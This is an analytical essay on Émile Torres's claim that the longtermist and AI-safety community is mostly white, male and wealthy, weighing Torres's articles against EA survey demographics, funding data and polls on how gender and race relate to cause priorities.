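# Émile Torres's objection that the existential-risk and longtermist community is too white, male and wealthy

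## What Torres claims

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, objects that a small group of mostly white, male and affluent people has decided which dangers to humanity matter and which futures are worth protecting. The group is a loose community of researchers, institutes and donors working on existential risk, longtermism and AI safety. Torres argues that its priorities reflect its membership, with a great deal of worry about superintelligent machines and rather little about climate change or poverty.

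An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing harm, including existential catastrophe. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism grew out of EA, which began with a focus on global poverty. The mild form of longtermism holds that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and the strong form holds that this is the most important one. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that a society that adopted the strong form would change much of what it prioritises.

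Torres is a former member of the community they criticize. They held a visiting post for some months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They also identified as a longtermist until about 2019, which they say they deeply regret in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (Truthdig, January 2023). Their critical essays of 2021 appeared under the name Phil Torres.

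### The articles in order

In July 2021 Torres published *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs. The essay starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to existential-risk institutes. Tallinn had told CNBC that climate change will not be an existential risk unless it runs away, meaning that warming feeds on itself past some threshold, as it probably did on Venus. Torres first offers the cynical explanation that Tallinn has a fortune of perhaps $900 million, that the super-rich will suffer least from a hotter planet, and that some of them already own remote places to sit it out. Torres grants that this is possible but prefers a "deeper reason", longtermism itself.

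The deeper reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose you could either lift 1 billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001 percent of the 10²³ people who, on one of Bostrom's estimates, could exist if humanity colonised our supercluster of galaxies. That tiny percentage is 10 billion people, so Torres says the longtermist would choose to benefit them. The expected numbers stay large even when the probabilities are small. Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill on a future of "only" 10¹⁴ lives, where cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, has an expected gain of a million lives. Compared with totals like these, even terrible climate damage over decades and centuries looks small unless it ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from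 climate change at 1 in 1,000 and from superintelligent machines at 1 in 10. Anyone who accepts all this will rank the two risks roughly as Tallinn does, whether or not they are rich.

Torres has conceded part of Tallinn's point. In *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to a critic of the 2021 essays, Torres tentatively agrees that climate change is unlikely to stop humanity, in the long run, from colonising space and filling it with simulated people. But Torres rejects defining existential risk by whether something would prevent that outcome. Torres and Tallinn therefore disagree about values here, although the example can look at first like evidence of a rich man's bias.

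Torres returns to wealth when explaining whom longtermism attracts. In Current Affairs, Torres writes that it is popular with the Western elite because it "tells them exactly what they want to hear", namely that they may worry less about poverty and ordinary global warming and are better people for it. In the reply to the critic, Torres restates this as a "sociological hypothesis" that the view attracts "wealthy white people" by giving them one more reason to look away from suffering in the Global South.

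A year later, in an August article in Salon (2022), Torres argues in the other direction, from the community's makeup to its ideas. They go through the most startling statements and business dealings of the people behind longtermism: Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, MacAskill, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. Near the end, Torres makes the fullest demographic statement in any of these articles. The community, they write, seems to have made "little effort to foster diversity" or to investigate futures that do not rest on "the privileged perspectives of white men in the Global North". They cite a 2020 survey of EA in which 76% of members were white and 71% male. Once you understand this "social milieu", they continue, you can begin to see how longtermists ended up with their worldview. They also ask whether the future MacAskill has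 in mind is that of indigenous peoples, of nearly 2 billion Muslims, or of the Global South.

That is the closest Torres comes to arguing from demography, and it takes up a few paragraphs at the end of a long article. Elsewhere Torres mentions the point only in passing. In *Selling "longtermism"*, published three weeks later, Torres (2022) calls EA "a male-dominated community" in an opening description, but the article is about marketing. In a January 2023 article for Truthdig, Torres complains that the community reveres certain thinkers for their intelligence, names seven of them, and adds in parentheses that all are white men.

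The same article discusses at length a racist email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996 and his apology for it, which Torres found badly inadequate. This criticism of particular people's attitudes is separate from the objection to the community's composition, because a community's demographic mix doesn't determine whether it tolerates such attitudes.

Torres put the objection most sharply in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. There they explain TESCREAL, their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that run from transhumanism (the project of re-engineering the human species) to effective altruism and longtermism. Torres writes that together these have produced a utopianism "crafted almost entirely by affluent white men", some in Silicon Valley and others at leading universities, who are now trying to "impose" it on everyone else.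 The acronym makes the accused group much larger and vaguer. As Asterisk's critical essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out, an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, but Torres tends to write as though anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds the rest. A description that fits the men who founded transhumanism in the 1990s may not fit the people who attend EA meetings now.

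More recently the emphasis has shifted toward the very rich. The introduction to an interview with Torres in Jacobin (2025) focuses on tech magnates such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and on a worldview in which digital posthumans replace human beings. This complaint is about what some very rich and powerful people want, so it does not depend on figures about who belongs to EA.

### Four claims

Torres does not use the make-up of the community as a separate argument in any of the articles from 2021 to 2023. It appears as a motive, an adjective or an aside, and removing every mention would do little harm to Torres's case against longtermism, which is mostly philosophical. Torres holds that nobody suffers when a possible person never comes to exist, and that people who believe in a goal of astronomical value may excuse terrible means of reaching it. Readers who find the demographic point persuasive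 are supplying part of the argument themselves. The remarks combine four claims that it helps to separate.

The composition claim is the factual claim that the community is mostly white, male and wealthy. ("Composition" means the mix of gender, race, nationality, education and wealth within a group.) Torres explicitly makes this claim about EA's members in one article, its most admired thinkers in another, and the inventors of a whole family of ideologies in a third. Surveys can test it for members, and a list of names is nearly enough to test it for leaders. The part about wealth needs the most care, because the survey figures that Torres cites cover only race and sex, and a movement can have a few billionaire donors while its other members may have quite ordinary incomes.

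The priority claim is a causal one, that the community's composition changes which risks it puts first. Torres also makes this claim, but in two versions that call for different evidence. In the August 2022 article, the milieu produced the doctrine. If so, women or members from poorer countries should rank the risks differently from the community's white men, and a more mixed group of founders would probably have drawn up a different list. In the texts on the 2021 essays, the doctrine attracts the people it suits. If so, those who join may well agree with each other whatever their background, and the evidence would have to come from people who encountered the arguments and didn't join. A correlation between being a white man and worrying about AI would fit both versions. It would also fit a third explanation, that training in computing or philosophy both brings people into the community and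 shapes their worries.

In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres blames much of the community's conformity on its $46.1 billion in committed funding, and reports knowing many people, some at the leading institutes, who find longtermism atrocious but keep quiet for fear of losing grants. If Torres is right about this, a far more diverse community with the same funders might have much the same priorities.

The soundness claim is that the community's composition gives reason to doubt its arguments. Readers mostly bring this claim to the article themselves. Torres comes close to making it when they trace the worldview to the social setting it came from, but by that point in the article they have already rejected the worldview on other grounds and are explaining how anyone came to hold it. A proper defense of the soundness claim would have to identify a premise that went unchallenged because nobody in the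 community had reason to challenge it. It would count against the claim if people from very different backgrounds examined the same premises and accepted them, or raised only doubts that insiders had already raised.

Torres also makes a legitimacy claim, that so narrow a group has no right to settle humanity's future for everyone, whether or not its arguments are good. Torres states it in June 2023 with the word "impose", and hints at it earlier in the reply to the critic, where they call it deeply unfair that the Global North has created almost all of the rise in extinction risk while people everywhere else, who might want nothing to do with it, are exposed too. The claim depends on how much power the group has, and Torres points to longtermists' influence at the United Nations, among billionaires and in the founding of AI companies. The claim is serious if that influence really does decide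 things for people who have no say, but much weaker if the members mainly publish papers and give away their own money.

### Beckstead's passage on rich and poor countries

Torres has more than once cited a passage that probably does more than any survey figure to persuade many readers of the objection. It comes from Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which compares saving lives in rich and poor countries. By ordinary humanitarian standards, Beckstead wrote, the two are about equally important. But richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving lives there may have larger "ripple effects". He therefore found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013),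 an interview published by the AI-safety institute MIRI, uses "ripple effects" to mean consequences that determine the path of human development.

The reasoning is that saving a life does direct good, which is the same everywhere, and also does good in the far future. An ordinary humanitarian looks mainly at the direct good and sees no difference between countries. A longtermist thinks the far-future good can be much larger than the direct good, so if saving a life in a rich country does more far-future good, it does more good overall.

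In Current Affairs, Torres quoted the passage at length, including its qualifying clause, and objected that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation. They also wrote that critics might say longtermism supports white supremacy, as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley defines the term. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, called this an egregious case of selective quotation. She replied that Torres had taken a few sentences from a 198-page thesis on another subject, and that Beckstead was not saying anyone's life is worth more in itself. She also argued that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. She added that Beckstead had joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge money to charity, in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and that he had given it years of work and donated thousands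 of dollars to poverty programmes on a graduate student's income of about $20,000.

Torres answered by reprinting Balwit's text with comments between the paragraphs. They gave Beckstead credit but said they were criticizing the idea. They argued that a theory has gone seriously wrong if it implies, even "in theory", that we should care more about people in rich countries, just as a theory has gone wrong if it implies we should kill babies, even if there are practical reasons not to.

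Balwit's reply rebuts any suggestion that Beckstead thought less of poor people, or that longtermists favour the rich in practice. It is less convincing on missing context, because the essay Balwit was answering included the clause about other things being equal, and because the conclusion follows from the main argument of the thesis once you add the premise about productivity. The point about cost is also weaker than it looks. A donor has to divide *d* + *r* by the price of saving a life. If that price is a hundred times higher in a rich country, donating to the poor country does more good only if the rich-country total is less than a hundred times larger. Balwit doesn't estimate the ripple effects, and on a view that allows *r* to be astronomically large, we can't assume that the poor country comes out ahead. But Torres's comparison with killing babies seems too strong. Many people who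 are not longtermists would vaccinate nurses first in an epidemic because of what nurses do for others, without concluding that nurses' lives are worth more.

The passage is weak evidence about composition. It shows a longtermist reaching a conclusion that happens to suit rich countries, and he reached it from stated premises that anyone can inspect. Perhaps a philosopher from a poorer country would have asked him why workers there produce less, and whether the history behind it leaves a debt. That is a reasonable guess, and a version of the soundness claim could start from it, but neither Torres nor Balwit offers a way to test it.

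Balwit's complaint about quotation fits Torres's later use of the material better. In an August 2022 Salon article, Torres shortened the passage and left out the sentence in which Beckstead says that rich-country and poor-country lives count about equally by ordinary standards. Torres also quoted Greaves as saying that, where most of us would transfer wealth from rich to poor, longtermist thinking suggests "something else might be better still", and wrote that this means transferring wealth in the opposite direction. Greaves does not say that in the quoted words. For a longtermist, the "something else" would more naturally be work on existential risk.

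## Who the community's members are, and what diversity efforts have changed

The composition claim is the easiest of the four to check, at least for ordinary members. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveys the movement every year or two, and 2,078 people answered the 2024 EA Survey. Of these respondents, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves another way. Three quarters were White and about a tenth were Asian. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked in the world. Politically, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right.

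The community looks even more lopsided by geography than by gender or race. A third of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and another 32% elsewhere in Europe. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, where most of humanity lives, and half of those respondents were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

Torres is right that the community's members are mostly white and male. The figures in the Salon article (76% white, 71% male) were for 2020. Rethink Priorities now puts the white share for that year at 81.5%, so if anything Torres understated it.

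In 2014, the survey's first year, 75.9% of respondents were men. The later figures are:

| Year | Men | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% |

The White share has fallen fairly steadily, while the share of men has hardly moved since 2018.

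People who joined EA recently are more often women, and less often White, than people who joined in its early years. The gender difference may have arisen because EA now recruits more women, or because it has always recruited women at about the same rate but lost them faster than men, leaving fewer women in the older cohorts. If recruitment had improved and the recruits had stayed, the overall share of women should have risen, but it was lower in 2024 than in 2018. The newer cohorts are therefore weak evidence of progress on gender. The community as a whole has become less White, however, so better recruitment probably did contribute to the change in racial makeup.

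These figures depend on who fills in the survey. Respondents volunteer, nobody has a list of everyone in EA to compare them with, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less involved people are less likely to answer. About 40% fewer people responded in 2024 than in 2022, and roughly three quarters of the 2022 respondents whom Rethink Priorities could track by account or email address did not appear in the 2024 data.

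The survey's results also depend on how people reach it. In 2024, 14.6% of respondents came to it through the blog Astral Codex Ten, and men were about three times as likely as women to have first heard of EA there. The share of respondents who first heard of EA from that blog rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. By a rough calculation, that rise alone would explain about a quarter of the three-point fall in women's share. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size, but these samples aren't random, and it's too early to say that the fall proves either side right.

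None of this weakens the claim about composition much. EA could be close to balanced only if the survey had missed an enormous number of women and people from poorer countries, and it is hard to think where they would be. The 2024 survey seems to be the most recent. Ballan was still summarising its results in February 2026, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

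### AI-safety researchers

Many people in EA work on malaria or farm animals, so the survey is only a rough guide to the people Torres has most in mind. The nearest equivalent for technical AI safety is a 2024 survey by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Among the roughly 125 researchers who took part, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, most were under 30, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum that more men than women name as their way into EA, so the sample may exaggerate the gender imbalance. There seems to be no later survey of the whole field.

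More recent figures on people entering the field come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each round. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the numbers of men and women in four successive rounds, the last in summer 2026. Women rose from 24% of applicants to 31%. Among applicants who met the mentors' standard, the share of women went from 30% to 21%, then 31%, then 28%, with no clear trend. Women passed at a higher rate than men in two rounds and at a lower rate in the other two, so selection doesn't seem to be where the field loses women. Most of the imbalance is already there when people apply. The data on race are too patchy to support many conclusions.

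ARENA, a five-week training programme in London, had a similar mix in 2026. Seven of its 26 participants were women, compared with ten of 29 in the previous round, though in groups this small a few people can change the proportion substantially.

These intakes are much less male than the 2024 survey sample. That could mean the field is changing, or only that beginners differ from the established researchers who answer a forum post. If the field is changing, its overall makeup could shift quickly because it is small. One rough estimate put it at 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety and security.

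### Who pays

The 2024 survey's demographic results don't cover income or savings. Respondents had an average age of 32, and almost a quarter were students. Their universities suggest that many come from comfortable homes, but that is a guess, and an Oxford graduate may still live on a small research stipend. The charge that the community is wealthy therefore depends mainly on its funders, for whom the evidence is much better.

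The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including a little over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. So roughly four fifths of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of a married couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Only part of the money goes to AI, but Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

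The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives estimates for the whole field. Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, or 72% of the total for the listed funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was second with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded by Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million. Tallinn's remark about climate change prompted Torres's first essay. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts 86% of that fund's grants under AI. These totals are rough because money passed between funders may be counted twice.

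The community has many small donors, but they have little influence. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that about 86,000 people gave through organisations of this kind in 2025, and that the organisations moved about $2 billion. Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell accounted for around 80% of it. About half of Coefficient's money went to reducing global catastrophic risks. Among organisations other than Coefficient and GiveWell, about a fifth of the money went to those risks and another fifth to climate change. That split doesn't show what ordinary members prefer either, because Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, received about $50 million from a single anonymous donor that year.

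Coefficient may soon be less dominant. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. That would reduce Coefficient's share to a little over half, although its chief executive wrote in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Moore also describes a possible "third wave" of donors, including newly rich people at the AI company Anthropic, but warns that nobody knows how much they will give or when. More donors would make the funding less dependent on one couple, but it would still come from very rich people, and more of it would come from people whose fortunes depend on AI.

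Some of the people with money and influence at this level are women. Tuna is half of the largest funding couple. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, oversees its work on catastrophic risks, and Natalie Cargill founded Longview. Nobody seems to have published a count of the community's leaders by gender and race, so the evidence is still a list of names, which changes depending on whether one looks for founders, philosophers or people who approve grants.

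### What the community has tried

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA's big conferences, published the main official statement, *CEA's Stance on Diversity and Inclusion*, in 2019. It gives practical reasons for wanting a more diverse movement: people should be able to thrive in it, talented newcomers shouldn't conclude that it is not for people like them, and the movement shouldn't miss important perspectives. The centre supports local groups in more than 40 countries, employs staff to handle complaints about discrimination and harassment, advises other EA organisations on hiring, and audits its own hiring for bias.

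In 2022, 46% of the centre's own staff were women and 18% were people of colour. Among that year's survey respondents, 29% were women and 22% were not White, so the staff had a much higher share of women but were no less white. The centre reports no measured effect on the wider community. Between the 2018 and 2024 surveys, the share of men went from 67.9% to 68.8%, and the White share fell from 83.4% to 75%. This comparison is crude because we don't know what would have happened without the centre's work, so we can't tell whether the centre affected either figure.

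WANBAM, later renamed Magnify Mentoring, began by matching women and non-binary people interested in EA with mentors, then opened to other under-represented people. In the 2024 survey, 52% of women and 43% of men said personal contact with people in EA was important to their getting involved, which is some reason to expect mentoring to help. But the mentees are a selected group, so we can't infer the community's make-up from theirs. A test of the programme would compare the share of mentees who stay in EA with the share of similar people without mentors who do.

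Other programmes try to bring in people from Africa, Asia and Latin America. ILINA, based in Nairobi, trains African researchers in AI safety. These programmes start from very low numbers, judging by the 2024 survey, which had few or no respondents from much of Africa, South East Asia and the Middle East. Programmes based in rich countries also draw a few people from elsewhere, and ARENA's 2026 participants included some from India and Argentina. A count of where the trainees end up would be needed to show whether this changes the field or mostly moves a few able people to London and San Francisco.

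There have also been public pledges. *EA Community Builders’ Commitment to Anti-Racism & Anti-Sexism* (Rockwell, February 2023) announced a statement that several professional organisers had drafted in response to recent events in EA, and invited others to sign. Such a pledge may matter to people deciding whether they are welcome, but its effect would be very hard to measure.

The biggest change in who joins may owe little to these efforts. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, but by 2024 that share had fallen below 10%. Over the same period 80,000 Hours, a career advice website with a large audience, grew from a minor route into EA to one that brought in almost 16% of respondents. It may have done more to change the racial mix than any explicit diversity effort, since it brought in 22% of respondents who are not White and 13% of those who are.

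### Whether the efforts answer the objection

Defenders of longtermism have often conceded the demographic facts. One reply to Torres's early essays granted that people have reason to be wary when mostly white, well-educated Western men try to solve the world's problems, but added that the community knows this and wants to hear from its critics. This is a fair answer to a charge of indifference. When Torres wrote in 2022 that the community had made "little effort" on diversity, the Centre for Effective Altruism had been working on it for years. On gender, it would have been more accurate to say that these efforts had achieved little.

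A critic can accept all of this and still say that recruiting different people to work on fixed priorities leaves the decisions unchanged. The way the programmes choose people provides some evidence for this. ARENA selects partly for how likely someone is to pursue AI safety, and advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people who already know the subject. MATS (2026) reviewed its own selection process and found that references from AI-safety organisations predicted admission better than other types of reference, and recommended pointing them out to reviewers. Such references may well be informative, but they are easier to get for people who already have contacts in the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism also worries specifically about putting off newcomers who are "EA-aligned".

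This complaint seems unfair to training programmes. A malaria institute also wants students who care about malaria, and nobody expects it to train people who would rather work on something else. The complaint is stronger against the movement as a whole, because EA presents its priorities as the outcome of an open inquiry, and the Centre for Effective Altruism says it doesn't want to miss perspectives. Most of the measures the Centre lists, such as complaints staff and fairer hiring, improve how people fare inside the movement but don't give anyone new a say over what it works on.

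Influence in the field depends heavily on money. Even if every MATS fellow next year were a woman from Nigeria or Peru, Good Ventures would still be Coefficient's largest source of funds, and Tallinn would still be paying for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. New people can gain influence by becoming grantmakers or by changing a donor's mind, and because the field is young, this can happen within a few years. Coefficient's president, for example, joined in 2021 in a junior research and grantmaking role. But whether different grantmakers would make different grants is an empirical question, and the critic's rejoinder assumes an answer.

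## Whether the make-up of the community shifts its priorities

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Far fewer prioritized climate change. Ballan reports that just over a third of respondents placed it near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding. So Torres's picture of people who worry about machines and neglect both the climate and the poor fits ordinary members on climate change but not on poverty.

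### What the surveys found about gender and race

The best evidence for the priority claim comes from the 2022 survey. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, analysed ratings from about 3,000 people, who scored each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). For each person, they subtracted the average rating of two near-term causes (global poverty and mental health) from the average rating of four longtermist ones (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks). They then used multiple regression to estimate how much each trait mattered among people who were alike on the others. The traits were age, year of joining, being White, being a man, being a student, living in the United States, and high engagement (describing one's own involvement in EA as considerable or high).

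Being a man and being White each predicted a stronger preference for the longtermist causes, though the effect of being White was slight. Men also gave lower ratings to poverty, mental health and animal welfare. Engagement had the largest association with preferring longtermist causes. In the raw figures, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged respondents.

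This gives Torres some support. But the regression didn't include income, so it can't show whether richer members are more longtermist. It also doesn't test the complaint about climate change, because neither average included climate change.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, men's odds of rating climate change higher were roughly half of women's, with other traits held constant. Political views mattered more, and respondents who were not on the left or centre-left had about a third of the odds of those who were. When people had to choose a single broad cause, women most often chose global poverty, while men leaned towards the long-term future. Rethink Priorities warns that its models probably overstate these associations.

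In 2024, women and non-binary respondents again rated climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, though Ballan describes the differences as small compared with the influence of engagement. The gender gap seems real, because it has appeared in the same direction in every EA Survey since 2018. The racial gap is much less certain. It was slight in 2022, and race made no substantial difference in 2024 when respondents divided EA's resources among broad causes.

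Nationality may matter more than race, but the data are thin. In the 2024 analysis, people outside the United States at first seemed to rate AI risk, climate change and mental health differently from Americans, but the difference came from a few countries that departed strongly from the general trend, including India and the Philippines. These are the sort of places that are missing from the community, according to the objection, but even the best-represented poorer countries averaged only about 20 respondents each.

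People's beliefs predict their priorities better than any of these characteristics do. Jamie E and Moss asked about four ideas: that effects on the very long-term future matter most, that low-probability, high-impact projects are worth supporting, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. Average agreement with the four had a correlation of 0.55 with the preference for longtermist causes, so it accounts for 30% of the variance. The 2019 models, which included gender, politics, diet and membership of various groups, accounted for between 2% and 15%. The comparison overstates the ideas' predictive power a little, because believing in longtermism is already quite close to preferring longtermist causes. Men also agreed with all four ideas more than other respondents did, so gender could affect priorities through these beliefs.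 Race had only a few small associations with the ideas.

### What an even split would change

Men made up about 72% of the 2024 sample, leaving out non-binary respondents. If men rate a cause *M* on average and women rate it *W*, the combined average is 0.72*M* + 0.28*W*. If EA had as many women as men, it would be 0.5*M* + 0.5*W*. The average would therefore move by 0.22 times the gap between *M* and *W*, so a gap of half a point on the five-point scale would move it by about 0.11 points.

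We can redo this calculation with real figures from the 2018 survey, which gave the share of each gender that called a cause a top priority. Counting only men and women, 69.5% of respondents that year were men, so the multiplier is 0.195 instead of 0.22.

| Top priority in 2018 | Men | Women | Actual mix | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 22.6% | 9.3% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| Climate change | 7.9% | 15.7% | 10.3% | 11.8% |

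With an even split of men and women, AI's lead over climate change falls by half, from about eight points to about four. That is a larger effect than the word "small" might suggest, and it could reverse the order of two causes that were already close. The order can also change for other reasons. In 2019 climate change narrowly overtook AI as a top priority, even though the sample was slightly more male than the one before.

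The arithmetic assumes that the extra women would think like the women already there, and that gender explains the whole gap. Some of the gap probably comes from how people arrive. LessWrong brings in more men than women, and in 2019 its members had 2.5 times the odds of making AI risk a top priority, even after controlling for gender.

The same calculation gives only a small shift for race, because the gap between White respondents and everyone else is slight. If the community went from three quarters White to one quarter White, the average would move by half that gap.

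A shift in members' average opinion might not change any grants. In a supplementary survey of about 600 people, members would have given 29.7% of EA's resources to global health and development and 23.2% to AI risk. Jamie E and Moss compare this with a 2019 poll of the movement's leaders, who wanted less for health and more for AI, which put them closer to the priorities that Torres objects to. Grayden, a commenter on the survey report, thought the difference arose partly because people who promoted global health had historically not been invited to the leaders' forum.

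### Engagement as a filter

The regression treats engagement as a background trait, like age, but engagement may itself depend on what people think of the movement's priorities. Suppose that people who care most about poverty or the climate tend to become less engaged or leave, and that more of them are women. Then comparing equally engaged men and women will understate the difference that gender makes, because many of the women who disagreed are no longer in the highly engaged group or the survey.

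Some people seem to have been persuaded by the arguments, though there is also evidence of filtering. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future. But differing cause preferences were also the second most common reason respondents gave that year for losing interest in EA. By 2020, highly engaged men and other highly engaged respondents rated longtermist causes about equally. Either persuasion or the departure of people who weren't persuaded would produce that agreement. Separating the two would require following the same people for years, including those who leave, which an annual survey of volunteers isn't designed to do.

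Grayden also objected that people count as highly engaged largely because they work directly on EA projects, so someone with a career in global health outside the movement looks less engaged, however committed they are. Moss replied that other signs of involvement show the same pattern. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge leaned towards longtermist causes, although the pledge originally focused on global poverty.

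Funding may account for some of the filtering. Another commenter, Devon Fritz, pointed out that most of the money for building the movement had gone to longtermist work, so it was unsurprising that longtermism has many adherents. Moss suspected that the support of prominent people had also drawn members to longtermism, partly independently of funding. If either explanation is right, a small number of people have a lot of influence over everyone else's priorities, much as Torres says of the funders.

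### People who never joined

Polls of the general public partly avoid the filter. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated a long list of environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women and men and women of other races did. Researchers call this the white male effect. It gives some reason to doubt that a group of white men would exaggerate the danger from AI, but it fits the charge that they would play down the danger from climate change.

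This finding may be a poor guide to this community, however. Most of the gap came from about 30% of the white men, who gave extremely low ratings. Like EA's members, these men tended to be well educated and well off. But they were also more conservative than other people and more trusting of the authorities, whereas EA's members lean heavily to the left.

A more recent poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 American adults directly about human extinction and let them pick up to three of its most likely causes.

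| Group | Picked AI or robots | Picked climate change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 34% |
| Men | 16% | 33% |
| Women | 17% | 35% |
| White | 16% | 33% |
| Black | 17% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 43% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 15% | 29% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 16% | 38% |
| $100,000 or more | 21% | 37% |

Gender makes almost no difference to either answer. The best-off group picked AI more often, which is the one result here that might please a supporter of the priority claim, but with only 242 people in that group the difference could easily be chance. And the better-off didn't play down climate change. They picked it more often than people with family incomes under $50,000 did. (A family on $150,000 is not Jaan Tallinn, of course, and no ordinary poll will find enough billionaires to say anything about them.)

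Party mattered far more. Among Democrats, 56% picked climate change and 12% picked AI, while among Republicans it was 12% and 18%. Young adults were also especially likely to pick climate change. EA's members are mostly young and left-leaning, so if they held the usual opinions of people like themselves, climate change would be near the top of their list. The longtermist argument about scale is the obvious candidate for why it ranks lower, though EA may also attract people who were unusual to begin with.

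Worry about AI has since become common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The change over time has little to do with fixed traits like race or gender. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. Working in technology doesn't seem to matter much either. In another YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of Americans overall. This is weak evidence against the idea that a background in computing explains the community's fears, because working for a technology company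 is not the same as studying machine learning.

The community is unusual in the priority it gives to the risk of extinction from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A more representative group might agree with the community that the danger is real and still spend its money on something else.

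A community with more women would not necessarily worry less about AI. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports this difference in expectations for the next 20 years. Women might worry about different things, though. Among applicants to one AI-safety training programme, interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. In a survey of people in the field, women were less in favour of "controlling" AI systems than men and more in favour of "coexistence". The community's make-up may well have more effect on what the AI-safety field works on than on whether people worry about AI at all. Torres's critics and defenders have both given that possibility less attention than it deserves.

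All of these polls are American, so they don't show how people in the Global South, whom Torres says the community has left out, would rank the risks.

### Andreessen and Qiushi

Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist, is white, male and wealthy, but he thinks the community's fears are baseless. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he lists existential risk among enemy ideas and argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. Other prominent accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, seem to come from much the same background, although nobody appears to have surveyed them. Being a rich white man is therefore not enough to make someone fear superintelligence. Andreessen's investments in AI companies are probably a better clue to his opinions than his race or gender.

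A defender of Torres could reply that a community's make-up influences which questions its members argue about, not which side they take. Andreessen and the longtermists both expect advanced technology to decide humanity's future, and neither treats the damage from ordinary global warming as the most urgent problem. The reply seems fair, but a defender who makes it gives up the more specific claim that the community's make-up explains why it ranks AI so high as a danger, since a group with the same make-up could rank that danger at zero.

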